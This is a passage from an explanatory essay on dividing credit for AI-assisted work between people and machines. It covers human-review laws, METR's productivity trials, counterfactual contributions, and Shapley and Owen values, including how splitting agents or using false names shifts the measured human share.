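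| The worker can overrule the system | Federal bill (2025): health workers could override clinical software when their patient's interest requires it |
| The reviewer must form an independent view | California bill (2026): reviewers of hiring or firing recommendations would have to compile their own evidence |
| People must perform certain tasks | Illinois bill (2026): AI couldn't perform nursing assessments, triage or discharge decisions |

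Rules of the first type are the easiest to satisfy with little effort. In 2026 Washington State passed a law requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. If an insurer's software proposes 400 denials a day and one physician reviews them all in eight hours, each patient gets 72 seconds. Unless the rules set a minimum standard for the review, the insurer can still report that a physician reviewed every denial.

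Khan reports that researchers have called such arrangements "procedural theater". Some bills exempt a company from disclosing its use of AI once any person has reviewed the result, so a glance at the document is enough. The worker may also take the blame for the system's errors, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls being in the "moral crumple zone". A California bill would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

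The right to override a system can be nominal too. A nurse may have the legal power to reject the software's advice but work for a manager who counts how often she does it. An earlier version of another California bill, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance metrics that push workers to accept the system's recommendations. The later version drops that ban but would still give workers "unimpeded authority" to override the system.

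Requiring independent evidence is a better safeguard, because gathering it takes time and leaves a record. If a manager must compile a separate file before firing someone, an inspector can check whether it merely repeats the software's output. Reserving whole tasks for people is clearer still, but it has the same weakness as process tests in customs law. Once AI drafts the notes that a nursing assessment relies on, someone has to decide how much a nurse must do for the assessment to count as hers.

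These rules are meant to protect patients, defendants and jobs, and they may do so even when the person contributes little. Khan calls them a hard-won victory against total automation. But like any process test, they do not specify how much of the surrounding work AI does.

### Roles or percentages

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) examine recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They argue that a percentage split between people and machines would be extremely difficult to quantify, and that papers don't need to state one.

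Their first reason is that, as in the market-report example, the number has no stable meaning until someone specifies what it measures. Possible measures for a proof include originality and importance, and some are highly subjective. A half-page lemma (an intermediate result used to prove a larger one) may resolve the main obstacle to a theorem.

The second reason is that contributions depend on each other. A person may simplify a problem so that an AI system can prove a lemma, which then lets the person finish the proof.

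Tian and Narayanan would have authors describe the roles at each stage:

| Stage | What the paper would report |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | Whether people supplied the question, AI refined it, or AI originated it |
| Finding a solution | Whether people used direct prompts, a long exchange, or an automated search or team of agents |
| Verifying it | Who checked the reasoning, and separately, how anyone certified the computations |
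| Explaining it | Whether AI wrote the text, the authors revised an AI draft, or people led the writing |

The human contribution to one paper in their survey differed between its two parts, so a single average figure would mislead. The paper proves the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, about how much one bit can reveal about noisy data, and then extends the work to several bits. AI systems produced the proof of the main theorem under the authors' high-level direction. For the extension, the authors chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence.

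The descriptions depend on what authors disclose. Of the 24 entries in the survey's comparison, 11 have no classification for how AI helped find the solution, because the public record didn't support one. Others have an asterisk to mark an inference. All 24 list people as having formulated the problem, but Tian and Narayanan acknowledge that authors might be unwilling to disclose that an AI system chose the question.

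Buyers and regulators need a cutoff, because an examiner has to issue or refuse a certificate and a bookshop has to decide whether a book gets a human-made sticker. For investors, Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that uncertainty about who contributed what is a distinct legal risk, which buyers should account for when pricing AI-assisted inventions.

But Tian and Narayanan themselves draw a line that isn't a percentage. They think that, except in unusual cases, nobody should publish a theorem until either qualified people or a proof assistant (software that verifies each logical step) has checked all its essential reasoning. One survey entry, on the capacity of a channel that randomly deletes bits, appears not to meet this standard. Its author wrote that he didn't fully understand the proof his AI agents had produced, and Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody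 had completely checked the reasoning in the version he released.

A legal distinction between human and AI contributions is often more useful to a buyer than a percentage. Someone acquiring a patent wants to know whether a named person conceived the invention in each claim, and someone licensing an illustration wants to know which parts the seller owns. Neither can learn this from a statement that the work is 70% human.

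The reply is stronger where money or permission depends on how much of the work is human. A government that pays a subsidy in proportion to human work can't calculate the payment from a row of icons. It has to choose a unit, such as hours or wages, and accept that firms can influence the measurement.

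## Dividing joint output by counterfactuals and Shapley values

A government that wants to pay for human work could also ask how much worse, slower or smaller the output would have been without a given contributor. This difference is that contributor's counterfactual contribution.

Suppose a client will pay $1,000 for the market report, but only if it contains both the analyst's judgment and the AI system's figures. Removing either one would lose the sale, so each has a counterfactual contribution of $1,000, and the two add up to 200% of the price. If the client would still pay $1,000 for a report by either one alone, removing one would not change the price, so both contributions would be zero.

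Most work is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the analyst alone would have produced a $600 report, the AI system alone a $200 one, and the two together a $1,000 one. Removing the analyst loses $800 and removing the AI system loses $400, which add up to 120% of the joint value. Each figure is useful by itself. For example, a firm deciding whether to keep its AI subscription should compare the fee with the $400. But neither figure is a share, and scaling them to add up to 100% doesn't work when both losses are zero.

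### Trials that withdraw AI

Researchers can measure an AI system's contribution by randomly choosing the tasks on which people may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI.

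Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI tools. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. On this evidence, taking the tools away would have raised their output per hour by 19%, so the tools' counterfactual contribution was negative. A count of lines would still have credited AI with all the code it wrote. The tools dated from early 2025, and much better ones have replaced them.

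The METR trial's design makes its result hard to inflate by relabeling work. Earlier studies of real work counted lines of code, commits or pull requests and found gains of 14% to 51%, but those counts also rise when AI writes wordier code or when developers split the same work into smaller pieces. In the METR trial, developers defined each task before random assignment, so splitting it afterward didn't change the time it took.

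The trial never had the AI system do the tasks alone, so it measures only one of the two contributions.

### Why the trials have become harder

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no speedup, and METR considers the data unreliable, mostly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

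Some people refused to join the study, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the people METR (2026) surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group.

If developers keep some tasks out of a trial, it can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI would shorten seven of them to 1.9 hours and the other three to 12 minutes. If she submits only the seven, the measured time saving is 5%, compared with about 30% for all ten. Time records also became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

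*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes further distortions. People in the group without AI may pick it up from colleagues or work harder to prove they can keep up, either of which makes AI look less useful than it is. They may also get discouraged and slow down, which makes AI look more useful than it is.

Governments and companies sometimes withdraw or introduce AI without asking for volunteers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) mentions studies of a company rollout and of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. But the ban was in 2023, and losing a chatbot then is a poor guide to losing today's agents. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests measuring AI's work by the hours an unassisted 2022 engineer would have needed, using old records of how long tasks took people. The tasks can't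 be in the models' training data, which limits how many records are usable.

METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so nobody would refuse to join to avoid working without it. However, the result measures only what one model adds over the other, and a firm that lost access to both would lose more.

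### Without AI, doing what?

Even a perfect trial requires deciding what people would be doing without AI. METR gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. In a more extreme version of the example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. METR calculates that this raises productivity by 67% on the old mix of tasks and by 200% on the new one, while the value of the engineer's work rises by 124%.

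Removing AI would therefore reduce output by 40%, 67% or 55%, respectively. All three figures are counterfactual contributions of the same AI system to the same engineer's day.

Asking people is cheaper than running a trial. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had made their work three times faster and, depending on the measure, 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If AI doubles the value of the work, its counterfactual contribution is half the total, and if it multiplies the value by 1.4, its contribution is 29%. METR doubts that the gains are as large as respondents reported. The developers in the 2025 trial had just finished the work and were still wrong about whether AI had sped them up.

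Chan and colleagues include randomized comparisons of people and AI among their metrics, but warn that these comparisons take significantly more effort than staff surveys or tests of AI systems alone.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing a project's value among its contributors so that the shares always add up to the whole. Each contributor's share is the value it adds when it joins the project, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined.

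For the $1,000 report that requires both contributors, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds $1,000. The average over the two orders is $500 each, so the human share is 50%. In the in-between case, the analyst adds $600 if she joins first and $800 if she joins second, an average of $700. The AI system averages $300.

The Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies four conditions, which mathematicians call axioms:

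| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The credits add up to the value of the output |
| Symmetry | Two contributors who would add the same amount to every possible team get equal credit |
| Null player | A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing |
| Additivity | The credit for two results together is the sum of the credits for each |

Two of these properties help keep relabeling from changing who gets credit. Because of additivity, the analyst gets the same total credit whether the firm treats two pieces of work as one project or two, whereas a count of tasks would change. A reviewer whose comments nobody reads gets no credit, because the report is worth the same without her. But if the firm's rules forbid selling a report until she clicks "approve", the sale depends on her. If it also depends on one analyst and one AI system, she gets a third of the credit for the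 click, and the human share rises from 50% to 67%.

The formula needs a value for every possible team, including teams that never worked together, and the axioms don't determine those values. Suppose the AI system's figures are worthless alone. If "the analyst alone" means this report with the AI system's figures cut out, which nobody would buy, the human share is 50%. If it means the report she would have written without any AI system, which would have sold for $600, the human share is 80%. A trial that withdraws AI can help estimate the value of the report written without AI, but valuing the incomplete report takes judgment.

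These values also change with technology. If next year's AI system could produce a $600 report alone instead of a $200 one, the analyst's share in the in-between case would fall from 70% to 50% because she would be easier to replace. This would happen even if she did the same work and the finished report still sold for $1,000.

### Splitting the AI system into agents

Now suppose the firm replaces its single AI system with two agents, one that gathers figures and one that makes charts. The analyst does what she did before, and the client gets the same report. There are now three contributors and six orders. This table lists who makes the report saleable by joining, first if it requires both agents and then if either agent could do the AI system's whole job:

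| Order of joining | Both agents required | Either agent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, agent 1, agent 2 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 |
| Analyst, agent 2, agent 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
| Agent 1, analyst, agent 2 | Agent 2 | Analyst |
| Agent 2, analyst, agent 1 | Agent 1 | Analyst |
| Agent 1, agent 2, analyst | Analyst | Analyst |
| Agent 2, agent 1, analyst | Analyst | Analyst |
| Human share | 2 of 6, or 33% | 4 of 6, or 67% |

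If a report requires the analyst and all n agents, she completes it only when she joins last, so her Shapley share is 1/(n + 1). If it requires her and any one agent, she completes it unless she joins first, so her share is n/(n + 1). With nine agents, her share is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second. With the thousands of agents that AI laboratories now run on a single problem, it would be close to zero in the first case and close to 100% in the second.

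Duplicate runs therefore raise the human share under the Shapley value but lower it in a count of hours. In the earlier agent-workday example, having four agents each do the whole job cut the human share of hours to 18%. If the job needed the researcher and only one of the four agents, the Shapley value would give the researcher 80% of the output.

The credit formula treats the agents as separate contributors because someone listed them separately. If an engineer described the same software as one system with two components, the human share would return to 50%.

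### Treating a group as one party

In 1977 the mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed fixing this by sorting the contributors into groups, then averaging only over orders in which each group's members join one after another. If the two agents form one group, they both join either before the analyst or after her. She completes the report in the half of these orders where she joins last, so the human share is 50%, whether the report requires both agents or only one. The same holds for any number of agents in the group.

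This removes the effect of splitting the AI system, but someone has to draw the groups. Suppose the analyst's firm buys its draft from a contractor, whose editor checks the AI system's work, and the client won't pay unless all three take part:

| Groups | Analyst | Editor | AI system | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| People, AI system | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
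| Analyst's firm, contractor | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

Grouping by employer is reasonable when companies are dividing revenue, and grouping people against machines seems natural for measuring a human share. But a company that wants a high human share has an argument for grouping by employer. Grouping AI agents raises similar questions. Two copies of one model could plausibly count as one party, but it's less clear how to treat two models from rival companies, or a model that calls on a search engine.

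Treating all people as one group and all machines as another also makes the measure insensitive to how much people do. If the output is worthless without both groups, the human share is exactly 50%, whether the analyst spent three weeks on the report or only clicked a button that the law required someone to click. The measure meets the invariance test's requirement on relabeling and restructuring, but not its requirement that a measure respond when people do less.

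### Splitting, merging and false names

Economists and political scientists have studied similar maneuvers in voting. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) considers players who have different numbers of votes and win if their combined votes reach a quota. The Shapley value measures each player's power as the share of possible joining orders in which that player's votes bring the total up to the quota.

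In their examples, three players have two votes each, so each has a third of the power. One of them then splits into two players with one vote each:

| Votes required to win | Combined power of the two halves | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1/2 | Gain |
| 5 of 6 | 1/6 | Loss |
| 4 of 6 | 1/3 | None |

Splitting in two can at most double a player's power, but it can also cut that power by a factor that grows with the number of players. Merging reverses the effect, so in the six-vote case the two halves' combined power would fall from a half to a third if they reunited. A player who takes over another's votes never ends up with less power than it had alone. Aziz and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a profitable split exists is computationally hard in general, though manageable when the numbers of votes are small. This difficulty offers little protection here, because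 a firm with a handful of agents can try every arrangement.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study sellers of training data who can submit it under several names. Their central example has the same arithmetic as the report that requires both agents. When one of two essential sellers splits into two names, that seller's share of the payment rises from a half to two thirds. From this they prove that no payment rule can always give each listed name its exact Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable.

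They show that the choice of formula affects who gains. The Banzhaf value, a relative of Shapley's, averages over possible teams instead of the orders in which parties join. When one of two essential parties splits in two under this formula, its combined share stays at a half, but the other party's share falls from a half to a quarter, and a quarter of the value is left unassigned. So if the owner of an AI system split it in two, the owner would not gain, but the share of an analyst working with it would still fall.

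Their own remedy resembles Owen's, except that software forms the groups by looking for signs that different submissions are really the same thing, such as near-identical content. It then pays each group as one party. In simulations, sellers who submitted copies or near-copies under several names earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under the new rule.

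Similarity can expose copies but not a clean split, in which each name submits different material. Burnat and Davidson say the payer needs other evidence to detect a clean split, such as linked accounts or trusted records of origin. An agent that gathers figures and one that makes charts are a clean split because their outputs look nothing alike. A log of which company ran them would connect them, but it wouldn't be enough to decide whether they should count as one party.

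### Crediting agents by Shapley value

Several recent proposals use the Shapley value to divide credit within teams of AI agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses it to produce training signals for teams of language-model agents. The method finds a team's value without a given agent by replacing that agent with a fixed baseline policy. The paper defends the result as fair, with "no credit inflation or free-riding".

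*What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) applies the Shapley formula to the skills that developers give an agent. It defends this choice on the grounds that the formula splits value among skills that duplicate each other and credits skills that work only in combination for what they make possible together.

Both defenses hold for a fixed list of contributors. The formula always divides the same total, but the owner of one contributor can get a larger share by listing it as two. This matters little in training, because the developer who assigns the credit also decides how many agents exist and gains nothing by inflating one agent's share. It would matter for a published human share, because the firm reporting the figure would also set up the agents.

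Approximating Shapley values can also bring back the original problem. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) credits each worker agent with the full run's score minus the score without that agent, and presents this as an approximation of Shapley values. If either of two workers could do the task alone, both get zero credit, as when either the analyst or the AI system could have written the report alone.

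Adding a person to such a team requires choosing another baseline, which specifies what happens when that person is absent. The report may be worthless if nobody replaces a missing analyst, but the client may lose nothing if another analyst takes over at the same wage.

### Credit and the choice of method

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider credit for work that someone could have produced in several ways, such as software, contracts and mathematical proofs. A programmer, for example, might build a feature on someone else's library or write everything from scratch. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that the only rule satisfying their four axioms is the Shapley value of the method the person actually used, whatever the alternatives were. They also prove that no such rule can always give the creator a reason to choose the most valuable method.

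Suppose an analyst can write a $600 report by hand or produce a $1,000 report that requires both her and an AI system. She gets $600 of credit for the handwritten report and $500 for the joint one. If her bonus depends on credit, she will write by hand, and the client will get a report worth $400 less. In the cases that Doron-Arad and Mossel construct for their proof, the method that earns the creator the most credit can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the value that the best method would.

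They show that dropping both additivity and a weaker version of it makes better incentives possible. One such rule divides the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to any of the methods. The analyst then gets $300 for the report written without AI and $500 for the one written with it, so she chooses to use AI. But the AI system would also get $300 of credit for the report it had no part in, so the rule would be a strange basis for a human-made label.

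### Agreeing on the inputs first

The Shapley value is most useful when the parties can fix its inputs in advance. Suppose a consultancy and an AI supplier want to share the revenue from a series of reports. They agree that they are the only two parties and sell trial batches written by analysts alone, by the AI system alone, and by both together. If the average prices are $600, $200 and $1,000, the consultancy gets 70%. The formula averages over who goes first, so the supplier can't demand more on the grounds that its system wrote the first draft. Neither side can claim all the revenue by arguing that the sale would have failed without it. They could repeat the trial each year as the AI system improves.

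A regulator who asks thousands of firms for their human share has no such agreement. Each firm would have to estimate what its AI system could have sold without any people, which for many products means guessing the price of something nobody made. People could also dispute who counts as a party. Writers whose work trained the AI system could say that the report would have been impossible without them. If they count as one more essential party, the analyst's credit falls from a half to a third, and the total human share rises to two thirds.
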